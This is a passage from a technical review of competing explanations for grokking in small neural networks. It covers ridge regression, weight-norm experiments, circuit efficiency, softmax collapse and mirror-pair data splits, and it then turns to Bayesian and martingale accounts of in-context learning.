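Another approach is to replace the network with a model simple enough for exact mathematics. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features and penalises large weights. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

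where $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of $m$ features of example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\theta$ holds the weights.

If there are more features than training examples, the examples do not determine all of $\theta$. Gradient descent quickly corrects the component of $\theta$ that affects predictions on the training examples. The other component does not affect those predictions, so the error gives it no gradient. Only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. Until it has shrunk, its random starting values make predictions on new inputs inaccurate.

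Xu and colleagues turned this into bounds on the two times. In their default experiment there are 100 examples and 1,000 features, the learning rate is 1, the decay is 0.0001, and the starting weights have a variance $\nu^2$ of 1. The time before the test error falls to $\epsilon = 0.01$ is at least

$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\epsilon}\right)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}=\frac{\ln 11.25}{0.000202}\approx 12{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

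The corresponding upper limit for fitting the training examples is roughly 1,500 steps for random data of this size. With a tenth of the decay, the first figure rises to about 120,000, but the limit for fitting the training examples stays the same because it does not depend on $\lambda$.

The proof shows that this mechanism is sufficient for grokking in a one-layer model with fixed features, no competing circuits and no softmax. A delay inversely proportional to weight decay is therefore no evidence that a network learns features or has multiple layers, competing circuits or a softmax. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) had already described a linear model that groks without learning features, and groks sooner with more weight decay, but Xu and colleagues were the first to prove every stage.

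Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer network and found that the delay depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way. But the right answer in their task was always zero, so the network could solve it by shrinking its outputs, whereas modular addition requires it to find a rule. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite a result that networks in lazy training, whose features are also nearly fixed, fail on modular addition unless they train on almost the whole addition table, so the ridge mechanism can hardly be the full explanation for grokking on that task.

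Xu and colleagues also tried to prove that grokking can come from a move out of lazy training, but left this as an open problem. Even if every neuron stays close to its starting point, the small changes in all of them together may be enough for the network to generalise early, and a proof would have to rule this out.

### Similar curves from different causes

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model in which several causes produce a similar delay. Each input contains one core feature, equal to the right answer (+1 or −1) times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ nuisance features of pure noise. The model multiplies the core feature by the product of two weights, $uv$, and each nuisance feature by a single weight.

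With a limited number of examples $n$, some noise happens to correlate with the answers, and the nuisance weights soon use it to fit most of the training data. The contribution of the core feature, $\theta=\varepsilon uv$, grows slowly at first because the feature is faint and because the gradient for each of the two weights is proportional to the other. Test accuracy reaches a chosen target when $\theta$ reaches some level $\delta$. If $\theta$ starts at $\theta_0$, this takes about

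$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0-\beta)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{d}{n},\quad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\rho}$$

Halving either the signal strength $\varepsilon$ or the surplus of examples over nuisance features, $\rho$, doubles the first factor. A smaller $\theta_0$ also lengthens the delay, but only logarithmically. Another delay appears when $d is almost as large as $n$, because the nuisance weights are then so large that the model can have learned most of the core feature and still do badly on new inputs. With 400 examples, $\theta$ has to reach 0.83 for 95% test accuracy if there are 360 nuisance features, and 0.94 if there are 395. In each case training accuracy rises early and test accuracy late, so one cannot tell the cause from the curves alone.

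This model groks without weight decay, and adding some makes the delay longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 360 nuisance features and $\theta_0 = 0.01$, the formula gives a wait of about 3,100 units of training time without decay and about 3,900 with a decay of 0.0001. With a decay of 0.001, the model never reaches 95%. In ridge regression, decay removes leftover noise that nothing else would remove. Here it also shrinks $u$ and $v$, which holds back the feature the model needs.

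Varying weight decay can therefore separate these two mechanisms, although it cannot separate most of the accounts in the table. If more weight decay shortens the delay in a real network, Gning and Dohmatob's mechanism is probably not the main cause of that delay. Their model also omits part of what a network has to learn, because the core feature is supplied as an input.

### Choosing what to measure, and when

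Accounts of what happens inside a network bring in another kind of freedom, because researchers can choose among many internal measurements and take them at different times. In July 2026, Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined one popular choice, the effective rank of the embedding. The embedding is the table of numbers that a network uses to represent each input symbol. One can split it into independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_i$, and the effective rank is

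$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Bigr),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

Effective rank equals 1 if a single pattern accounts for everything, and 10 if ten patterns have equal strength. A low effective rank suggests a simple representation.

The rank measured when test accuracy first reaches 90% can overstate the rank of the finished circuit. Truong trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 59 for 200,000 steps and found that the rank kept falling long after that point. In the addition runs that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The rank at 90% accuracy was typically three to five times the final value. In transformers, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

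The common practice of stopping measurement at grokking can also distort comparisons. Truong held the weight norm at different values, and two neighbouring values gave ranks of 46 and 48 at the moment of grokking. By the end of training, the ranks were 42 and 12. Someone who stopped at grokking would have concluded that the norm made no difference to the complexity of the solution. Truong does not identify any published study that reached a wrong conclusion this way, so the result does not overturn earlier findings.

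Different measures also change at different times. The rank settled about 18,000 steps after grokking on addition, roughly as long as the network had taken to grok. Truong cites another study in which a measure of how well the Fourier components work together reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. The rank suggests that the network generalises first and simplifies later, while the Fourier measure suggests that an organised circuit forms before the network generalises. Both can be true, but a researcher who reports only one measure can make the timing fit a preferred explanation.

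The choice of measure also affects how abrupt grokking looks. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates a dimension from bursts in the gradients and finds that it changes gradually throughout training. In the same study, a measure of how unequally the weights are distributed rises by 25% for about 50 passes through the data, around the time the network generalises. People could therefore cite the study as evidence for either gradual learning or sudden reorganisation, depending on which measure they chose.

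Fixing the measure and the prediction in advance removes much of this freedom, and Truong did so twice, with negative results both times. In the two-layer networks, those held at a higher norm almost always had a lower final rank. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −1.0 for both addition and multiplication. Truong preregistered a test of whether this apparent law held more generally. The correlation was +0.14 on transformers and +0.4 in the original networks when weight decay set the norm.

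The other preregistered test concerned layer normalisation. In a transformer without it, 87% of the fall in rank came before grokking, compared with 25% when it was added. A natural explanation is that normalisation makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. Truong tested this by adding a simpler component that has only this effect on the embedding. Truong predicted beforehand that less than 40% of the fall would come before grokking, and that the norm and the rank would have a correlation below −0.30 after grokking. The second prediction held, with a correlation of −0.56, but 90% of the fall came before grokking. Truong rejected the explanation because the plan required both predictions to succeed, though the correlation alone would have appeared to confirm it.

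### What toy settings are good for

Truong's two failures also support using toy settings, because finding them took little compute. Training a large language model dozens of times to test whether a correlation holds would be impractical. With a small network, researchers can change one component, keep the data the same and repeat the run from many random starts.

In modular addition, researchers also know one correct solution, the Fourier circuit. Nanda and colleagues warn that their measures of its growth are specific to small networks and to that task. Without a known solution, it is much harder to tell whether a measure tracks the circuit that solves the task or something else that changes at the same time.

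Small models are especially useful for refuting claims that something is necessary. The ridge regression proof refutes the claim that grokking requires several layers or changing features, and the proof by Gning and Dohmatob refutes the claim that it requires weight decay. Artificial models can serve as counterexamples because a claim about all cases of grokking covers them too. Showing that a cause operates in larger networks requires evidence from those networks, because findings can change with model size, as they did in research on which attention heads matter for in-context learning.

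### A small experiment that did discriminate

A toy setting can also separate two accounts if someone finds a control for which they imply different results. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the abruptness of grokking. Researchers often compare grokking to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The alternative is a smooth crossover, such as butter softening, which may look steep but has no sharp boundary. A single steep curve can't distinguish the two, because even a true phase transition looks slightly rounded in a small system.

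Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a crossover by comparing systems of different sizes. As the system grows, a phase transition keeps getting sharper, while a crossover eventually stops sharpening. Bi and colleagues used the modulus $p$ as the system size and varied the share of the table used for training, keeping the transformer and its training settings the same. Late in training, they measured how strongly the five largest patterns of variation in the network's internal representation dominated the rest. Their 6,500 runs on addition covered 13 primes and 10 training shares, with 50 random starts for each combination.

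Near the boundary between too little and enough data, some runs end with an organised representation and others do not, so the measure varies most from run to run. The height of this peak is where the two accounts differ:

$$\text{transition: } \chi_{\max}\propto p^{a}\qquad\qquad \text{crossover: } \chi_{\max}\propto 1-e^{-bp}$$

The first formula grows without limit, while the second levels off. Both have two adjustable numbers, counting the constant in front, so neither has the advantage of an extra one. The transition formula scored 11.4 points better on Akaike's criterion, so the measured peaks are about 300 times as probable under it as under the other formula ($e^{11.4/2}$).

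Bi and colleagues then repeated the analysis closer to the boundary, with six primes between 149 and 397 and training shares from 36% to 46%. The advantage rose to 16.8 points, or a factor of about 4,400. Subtraction and multiplication had given advantages of 9.2 and 8.7 points in the first experiment. If there is a transition, the curves for a second statistic should cross at the same training share for every prime. As expected, the crossings lay close together, near 39% in the first experiment and near 42% in the second, and their spread narrowed from 5.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

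These are strong results for a comparison between two formulas, but each prime contributes only one peak, so the fits use just 13 points and then six. Bi and colleagues tested only the simplest formula for a crossover, and a slower crossover might level off beyond the largest prime they used. The result also depends somewhat on how many patterns the measure includes. Using the three largest patterns led to the same conclusion as using five, but using ten weakened the result.

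It is still unclear whether the transition is a jump, as in freezing, or continuous, as when a heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism. The first experiment gave weak evidence for a continuous transition, and the second for a jump. But a jump should split the runs near the boundary into two distinct groups, and the runs formed only one.

Bi and colleagues compared the final states of networks trained on different amounts of data. A sharp boundary between those states does not establish that the rise in test accuracy during a single run, which is what usually surprises people, is a phase transition. The boundary also does not favour the weight norm explanation over circuit efficiency, since either might produce it. Training stopped after at most 40,000 steps, and networks take longer to grok when they have less data, so some networks just below the boundary might have generalised with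 more training.

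## Tests between the explanations of grokking

The boldest predictions of the circuit efficiency explanation concern networks trained on close to the minimum amount of data needed for grokking. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used their explanation to predict two behaviours near that minimum that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then tested for both.

### Taking examples away after grokking

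On their account, weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, and memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The first prediction follows in three steps:

1. Train a network on more examples than the critical size until it groks. The circuit that follows the rule is then the more efficient one and has most of the norm.
2. Continue training on a subset smaller than the critical size. The rule still gives the right answer to every remaining example, but so few examples take little weight to memorise, and the memorising circuit becomes the more efficient one.
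3. Weight decay should then move the norm back to the memorising circuit, and test accuracy should fall.

Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. A fall in test accuracy alone would be weak evidence for the account, because networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one (catastrophic forgetting). But the account also predicts that the network should forget even when the experimenter only removes examples and adds none, that the final test accuracy should drop sharply once the subset is smaller than the critical size, and that the strength of the weight decay should not affect the final accuracy.

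Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on subsets of different sizes with several strengths of weight decay. Networks given larger subsets kept their test accuracy, but it fell to nearly zero for those given small ones. Accuracy dropped sharply between these sizes, and the curves of accuracy against subset size were almost the same for every decay strength. Other tasks gave the same pattern.

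It is harder to say which rival explanations this result counts against. In its simplest form, the weight-norm account seems to imply that the network should go on generalising, since its norm is already right and removing examples does not obviously change it. A defender could reply that the right norm depends on the training set, and that no norm is right when the set is too small. The lazy-training account gives no evident reason for a network to lose good features once it has learned them, but it doesn't rule this out when training uses weight decay. The slingshot and softmax-collapse accounts imply nothing either way. So the experiment excludes only accounts on which a network that has learned the rule never stops using it.

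Circuit efficiency implied a sharp threshold that does not change with the strength of weight decay, and none of the rival explanations did. A harder test would repeat the experiment without weight decay. Nothing in the circuit-efficiency explanation would then favour the memorising circuit, so the network should keep the rule.

### Stopping halfway

The second prediction, semi-grokking, is that the test accuracy of a new network trained on a dataset close to the critical size might rise late and only part of the way. The two circuits are about equally efficient at that size, so training might settle on a mixture of them.

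Whether a mixture is stable depends on how weights combine into logits. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues use, multiplying every weight in a circuit by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of layers. A circuit that supplies a share $s$ of the logits therefore needs a norm proportional to $s^{1/\kappa}$, and weight decay penalises the square of the norm. If two equally efficient circuits supply half each, their combined penalty, relative to that of one circuit supplying everything, is

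$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2/\kappa} = 2^{\,1-2/\kappa}$$

With one layer this is 0.5, so training should settle on the mixture. With three layers it is about 1.26, so training should settle on a single circuit, without semi-grokking. Real transformers don't match this model closely enough for it to settle the question, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking.

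Partial generalisation was also difficult to find. The training time needed to generalise grows extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, and the critical dataset size varies with the random initialisation. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, hoping that the two circuits would match in efficiency in some of them. At least six networks ended with clearly partial generalisation, and the one shown in detail reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

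Memorising alone doesn't explain the 83% accuracy. The training set covered 12 to 16% of the table, so a network that had memorised its training pairs and learned that order doesn't matter would get only about 15% of the test pairs right. But Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised completely with longer training. If so, the plateau was a stage on the way to generalising rather than a balance between two circuits. Such stages could also occur if features improve gradually. Because the circuit efficiency explanation allowed for either outcome, semi-grokking supports it less than ungrokking does.

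Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of the table, twice the estimate of Varma and colleagues. Part of that gap probably comes from shorter training, since they trained for at most tens of thousands of steps, while some of the semi-grokking runs went on for millions. They also tested distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns. With 20% of the table for arithmetic modulo 107, ordinary training produced no generalisation in 30,000 steps, but a network whose teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113 generalised quickly. This doesn't refute the critical size, because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the right answers alone, so the two networks weren't trained on equivalent data.

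### Removing the rounding errors

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes a test of the idea that softmax collapse stops networks from generalising. If it does, test accuracy should stop rising when the collapse begins, and keeping more digits when calculating the softmax should make both happen later. No other explanation of grokking gives the number of digits such a large effect, and most imply that it should hardly matter.

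Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, calculating the softmax with 16, 32 or 64 bits per number. At every pass they counted the training examples whose gradient had partly rounded to zero. Generalisation stopped when this rounding set in, which happened later with 64 bits than with 32. When the networks trained on only 40% of the addition table, the rounding set in before test accuracy had risen at all, even with 64 bits. They also imitated the rounding by setting the gradient for the right answer to zero, which stopped generalisation in much the same way.

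Replacing the softmax with StableMax let the networks generalise from the same 40% of the table without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. This narrows the scope of the circuit efficiency explanation, since something other than weight decay must have favoured the rule in these networks.

StableMax changes more than the rounding. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 17 and the other a logit of 0. Under ordinary softmax, the loss is about 0.00000004, so the example has almost no further effect on training. Under StableMax, the right answer gets a probability of 18/19 and the loss is still 0.054. This much stronger training signal, rather than the absence of rounding errors, could explain the grokking.

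Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, supply the cleaner intervention. They leave the loss as it is and correct only the arithmetic. Let $m$ be the lead of the right answer's logit over all the others combined. The gradient for the right answer can take two forms that are equal on paper:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Standard software uses the form on the left. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ passes about 16.6, and the gradient becomes zero. The form on the right never subtracts two nearly equal numbers and stays accurate until $m$ is about 88.

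With the corrected arithmetic and weight decay, networks still grokked addition modulo 31, and did so sooner than with the standard software from all five random starts. They reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard software. So rounding errors can lengthen the delay, but they are not needed to produce it. Without weight decay, on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, the standard network climbed to 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250 and then fell to 23%, while the corrected one continued to 85%.

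That sudden fall was a slingshot, and the correction made the slingshots disappear. Barron and colleagues trace them to the way rounding interacts with Adam. While the gradients are nearly zero, Adam's running average of their size shrinks too. Later, weight decay or a leftover gradient pulls a few examples back below the limit of 16.6, and their gradients return abruptly. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny average, so its step is far too large.

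Two accounts that looked like rivals therefore describe successive parts of one process in these networks, and slingshots are not necessary for grokking even with Adam. A narrower version of the slingshot account remains plausible for the networks Thilak and colleagues used, which had normalisation before the last layer and no weight decay. Barron and colleagues argue that each spike in those networks inflates the weights and so makes later steps smaller relative to them, which can help as a side effect.

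Prieto and colleagues make a second claim, that the growth of the logits delays generalisation well before any rounding error occurs. To test it, they removed from each gradient $g$ the part that merely enlarges the weights $w$ along their current direction:

$$g_{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, which is good evidence that something about scale causes it. But a small step at right angles to the weights also leaves their norm almost unchanged, so the experiment cannot show whether the logits or the norm were responsible.

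### The dispute over the weight norm

Kumar and colleagues, in their main example, and Prieto and colleagues, using StableMax, reported networks that generalise while their norm rises. Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Golechha that reports the same for handwritten digits and film reviews and concludes that the norm is only correlated with grokking. Singh and colleagues also saw the norm rise in networks trained without weight decay, but this is weaker evidence because those networks learned from a teacher that had already grokked. A network they trained on 30% of the table with neither a teacher nor weight decay had not generalised after 15,000 steps.

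These results refute the claim that the norm has to fall. The norm could still have an effect, since a rising norm might delay generalisation without preventing it.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a March 2026 preprint by Manir and Rupa, provides some of the evidence on the other side. They recorded the root mean square of the weights, a measure of their typical size, when each of six networks grokked on addition modulo 97. In the five networks of the same width, it averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The sixth network, which was narrower, grokked at 0.0695. They conclude that each width has its own threshold, and that other design choices affect only how fast a network reaches it.

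One run per network is limited evidence for that claim. The five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, a difference of almost 60%, and the lowest and highest come from two transformers that differ in weight decay. The norms were also near the bottom of a long decline when the networks grokked, so anything that happened late in training would have happened at a similar norm. The most striking comparison is between two networks with different activation functions, the simple curves that each neuron applies to its input. Manir and Rupa report that one took 6.9 times as long as the other to reach almost the same norm. But the slower network also had half the weight decay, and it took only 3.3 times as long as the network with matching decay.

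Chou and colleagues question another piece of evidence for the weight-norm account, the delayed generalisation on handwritten digits that *Omnigrok* produced by enlarging the starting weights. In their analysis, the encoder's output first gets worse under this unusual training recipe, whereas it improves steadily on arithmetic tasks, and the readout is badly matched to the encoder's output. If they are right, the digits example is a different phenomenon with a similar accuracy curve, and is only weak evidence about grokking on arithmetic.

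Holding the norm fixed, as Truong and colleagues did in June 2026, is a stronger test than recording it. Their networks generalised at every held norm, but the time grew exponentially:

$$T(\rho) = C\,e^{\alpha\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the held norm divided by the norm at which the network generalises when left alone, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is about 7.5. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the wait by

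$$e^{7.5\times 0.2} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

A network that normally takes 4,000 steps would need about 18,000 with its norm held a fifth higher.

The formula fits more than the original four points. In a finer sweep of ten norms on addition modulo 59, it fitted well up to 25% above the usual norm, with an exponent of 7.64. At 30% above, the wait was about 0.7 times what the formula implies. Four moduli between 41 and 71 gave exponents between 7.1 and 7.9. In a transformer without layer normalisation, the exponent was about 15, which implies that the wait is 22 times as long when the norm is held 20% higher. The measured median wait rose by a factor of 15, from 6,608 steps at the usual norm to 99,920 at 20% above it.

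Truong and colleagues also checked that rescaling did not itself change the time to grok. Networks rescaled at every step to the usual norm took about as long to grok as networks left alone. In another control, they started networks with small weights and then let them train freely. The norm returned to its usual value, and the networks grokked at the usual time. The delay formula in *Omnigrok*, which depends on the starting norm, predicts little or no delay for these networks, so the result counts against the formula's simple form on this task.

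Truong and colleagues respond less convincingly to the objection that holding the norm fixed might only imitate stronger or weaker weight decay. They accept this for norms below the usual value, but argue that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow states at norms of 63 to 71. They compared decay strengths from 1 to 8, but in the same preprint, networks with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, so weaker decay does reach at least the lower end of that range. On the task of multiplying a few hidden values, holding the norm high had no more effect than weak decay, and the separate delay did not appear.

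For these small networks, the experiment therefore rules out both the threshold version of the weight-norm account and the view that the norm makes no difference. The remaining claim is that the norm affects when grokking occurs, and it applies only to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. The experiment provides no evidence for or against the circuit-efficiency and slow-encoder accounts, because it didn't directly change the circuits or the features.

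### Giving the network the structure it has to find

If the delay is the time a network needs to form useful features, supplying those features should shorten it. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, a preprint from July 2026 by Gunner Levi Howe, describes a direct attempt. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with an extra objective that sorts the training pairs into groups and pulls together the network's internal representations of pairs in the same group. For a pair $i$ and another member $q$ of its group, the objective lowers

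$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of pair $i$, scaled to length 1, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.1. The value is small when $z_i$ is closer to $z_q$ than to the representations of other pairs.

Only the grouping differed between conditions. The true grouping put pairs with the same sum together, so (60, 50) joined (6, 7), since both give 13. A related but wrong grouping put pairs with the same difference together, so (60, 50) joined (12, 2). The third grouping was random, with groups of the same sizes as the true ones.

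The related structure is a good control because a circuit for subtraction needs the same sines and cosines of both numbers as the Fourier circuit for addition. The formula $\cos(A-B)=\cos A\cos B+\sin A\sin B$ uses the same products as $\cos(A+B)$, with one sign changed. A network that learns to group by difference therefore learns the right features but combines them in the wrong way for addition.

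The extra objective also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To see whether the norm alone explained the results, Howe recorded its course in runs with the true structure and imposed it on networks trained in the ordinary way. Every run ended after at most 50,000 passes through the data:

| Training | Runs that generalised | Median passes to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
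| True structure | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on the strength of the objective |
| Related structure | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random structure | 0 of 20 | More than 50,000 |
| Ordinary, with the norm copied from the true-structure runs | 0 of 15 | More than 50,000 |

The clearest result is that ordinary training failed at two to three times the usual norm, while networks trained with an objective based on the true or the related structure generalised at similarly high norms. The exponential formula predicts the failure, but it holds only for networks without such an objective, so the norm cannot be the only thing that determines how long generalisation takes. The failed networks had logits of around 10,000 and gave their answers probabilities close to 1, as the softmax-collapse account predicts.

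Howe concludes more broadly that the delay in grokking is the time needed to form the right structure, but the table only partly supports this. Ordinary networks generalised every time, so the true structure made success less likely. It also slowed the typical run, except at its highest strength, where the median run took 80% as long as an ordinary run from the same random start. The random grouping works against generalisation, because the network can satisfy it only by memorising. None of its 20 runs generalised, which shows that a conflicting demand can block generalisation or delay it beyond 50,000 passes. Truong and colleagues had once stopped too early and mistaken a long delay for prevention, and the same could have happened here.

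A follow-up prediction was more successful. If shared features matter, a learnable grouping that sines and cosines cannot easily express should fail as the random one did. Howe reports from a companion preprint that only 1 of 15 networks generalised with such a grouping, which used bands of magnitude.

Howe also found that holding the norm at 45 while using the true structure made all ten networks generalise, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. Most of this speedup should not be credited to the structure, because a lower norm produced a similar speedup without any extra objective in a similar transformer that Truong and colleagues trained on a smaller table. Holding the norm 15% below its usual value cut the wait from 6,608 steps to 718, a factor of 9.2.

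The experiment gives the slow-encoder account some support but does not settle the question. In all 51 runs that generalised, measures of ordered structure started to rise before test accuracy did. Chou and colleagues would expect this, but so would anyone who accepts that the Fourier circuit forms gradually. These results also come from only one task and one small network.

### Keeping mirror-image pairs together

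The newest account comes from a preprint of October 2026, in which Tian and colleagues describe training as movement through regions of low loss. For a dataset $D$ and a small threshold $\epsilon$, the region contains every setting of the weights whose loss is low enough:

$$S(D)=\{\,w : L(w,D)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The training data define one region and the test data another. A network groks if it first enters the part of the training region outside the test region and later drifts into the overlap. Tian and colleagues hold that the root cause of grokking is misalignment, meaning that a large part of the training region lies outside the test region. In their account, weight decay, the learning rate and the starting weights affect only the route the network takes through these regions.

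Stated this way, the claim that grokking needs some misalignment is close to true by definition, because a network is in one region and outside the other whenever its training loss is low and its test loss is high. Evidence for the account has to come from its predictions about which datasets produce grokking.

The regions depend on how one divides the data, so a different division might prevent grokking even with the same network and training settings. Tian and colleagues tested this on the table modulo 97, in which $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ have the same answer. They always kept these two on the same side of the division, with 4,705 pairs for training and 4,704 for testing. Over ten random starts and divisions, the networks memorised the training half, but test accuracy stayed low throughout 150,000 passes. The same network grokked when trained on an ordinary random half.

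The experiment does rule out some claims. Slingshots appeared in the networks that failed to grok, so they are not sufficient for grokking. A few Fourier components also stood out in these networks, though less than in grokked ones, so a partial pattern of this kind is not reliable evidence of grokking. The number of training examples alone cannot determine whether a network groks, since the two halves were the same size.

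A simpler explanation is that the mirrored half contains fewer different facts. A random half includes at least one member of a given mirror-image pair with probability $1-0.5^2=0.75$, but the probability is only 0.5 when the two members stay together. Of the 4,753 different sums in the table, counting $a+b$ and $b+a$ once, a random half contains about 3,540 and the mirrored half about 2,380. A random training set that covered so few would be only about 30% of the table.

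Tian and colleagues themselves supply the figures to test this. They varied the size of a random training set, and separately varied how many mirror-image pairs stayed together in a training half. Arranged by coverage, the two sets of runs fall into a single order:

| Training set | Different sums covered | Grokked within the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the table | 75% | Yes |
| Random 45% | 70% | Yes |
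| Half the table, 60% of mirror-image pairs together | 68% | Yes |
| Half the table, 70% together | 65% | No |
| Random 40% | 64% | No |
| Half the table, all together | 50% | No |

A single threshold between 65% and 68% accounts for every row. A smaller effective dataset therefore explains the failure at least as well as the shape of the regions does, and needs fewer assumptions. Tian and colleagues would partly agree, since they describe the mirrored half as carrying less information. But then misalignment isn't needed to explain the result of their own best experiment. On their scheme, a network that memorises and never generalises also has misaligned regions, but it lacks enough information to learn the task.

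The result is consistent with a critical dataset size if the two orders of a sum are counted as one example instead of two. Counting this way makes sense if the network treats both orders alike, because the second order then adds little to memorise. However, the experiment does not directly test circuit efficiency, because these networks had no weight decay. It also does not show that the mirrored division prevents grokking permanently. Grokking takes longer with less data, so 150,000 passes may have been too few.

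Another split of the table could distinguish between the two explanations. It would keep all mirror-image pairs together and put three quarters of them in the training set. Coverage would then be 75%, the same as for a random half, so the network should generalise if coverage is what matters. The low-loss-region account makes no definite prediction here until someone can measure the misalignment before the run, and Tian and colleagues consider the direct calculation infeasible. They instead tried many learning rates and decay strengths and counted the settings that led only to memorising. On a harder task, $x^y$ modulo 1997, that count fell to zero as they added data, a result that almost every account of grokking predicts.

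## In-context learning: four explanations and the tests they met

Tests of in-context learning tend to use either a pretrained language model or a small transformer trained on an artificial task, and findings from one often don't hold in the other.

Four explanations of in-context learning have each faced at least one serious test. The first is that the model infers the task from the prompt, roughly following Bayes' rule. The second is that the model runs gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. In the other two, in-context learning comes from particular attention heads, either induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task.

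### Inferring the task from the prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models learn in context by working out what kind of text they are reading. They have to do the same to predict the next word of a short biography, which usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The paper calls the hidden kind of text a concept. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers a concept in which nationalities follow names, and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

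On this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Each concept contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. These probabilities can shift quickly without any change to the network's parameters. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to "list of English words with French translations", and each line of the prompt is 20 times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. The concept's probability rises to 17% after one line, 80% after two and nearly 99% after three.

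Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model's top answer becomes the best possible one, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. The format is odd because real biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design without attention heads, on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt, so in-context learning doesn't always require attention heads.

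*Learning without training* (2025) cites a 2022 result that replacing the answers in the examples with random ones doesn't dramatically hurt a language model's performance. This fits well with the view that the model only has to recognise a task it already knows, since the inputs and the format may be enough for that. A model learning the task from the examples alone should do much worse when the answers are wrong.

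### The martingale test

Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, and statisticians call such data exchangeable. A Bayesian model that treats the patients this way should give the 51st and the 100th the same chance of recovery, because it knows no more about one than about the other. In general, after $n$ observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, it should satisfy

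$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1$$

The martingale property implies that a model's predictions shouldn't change, on average, when data it has generated is added to its context.

For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. After two heads and a tail, this is 3/5. If the model then generates the next toss itself, it adds a head with probability 3/5, which changes the probability of heads to 4/6, or a tail with probability 2/5, which changes it to 3/6. The average is still $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac46+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36=\tfrac35$.

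A predictor that exaggerates the majority fails this test. If it squares $h+1$ and $t+1$ before comparing them, its prediction starts at 9/13, or 69.2%, and rises to an average of 70.8% after one invented toss drawn from its own prediction. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) warns that designing a network to ignore the order of its context does not guarantee the martingale property. This predictor is an example, because it ignores the order of the tosses and still fails.

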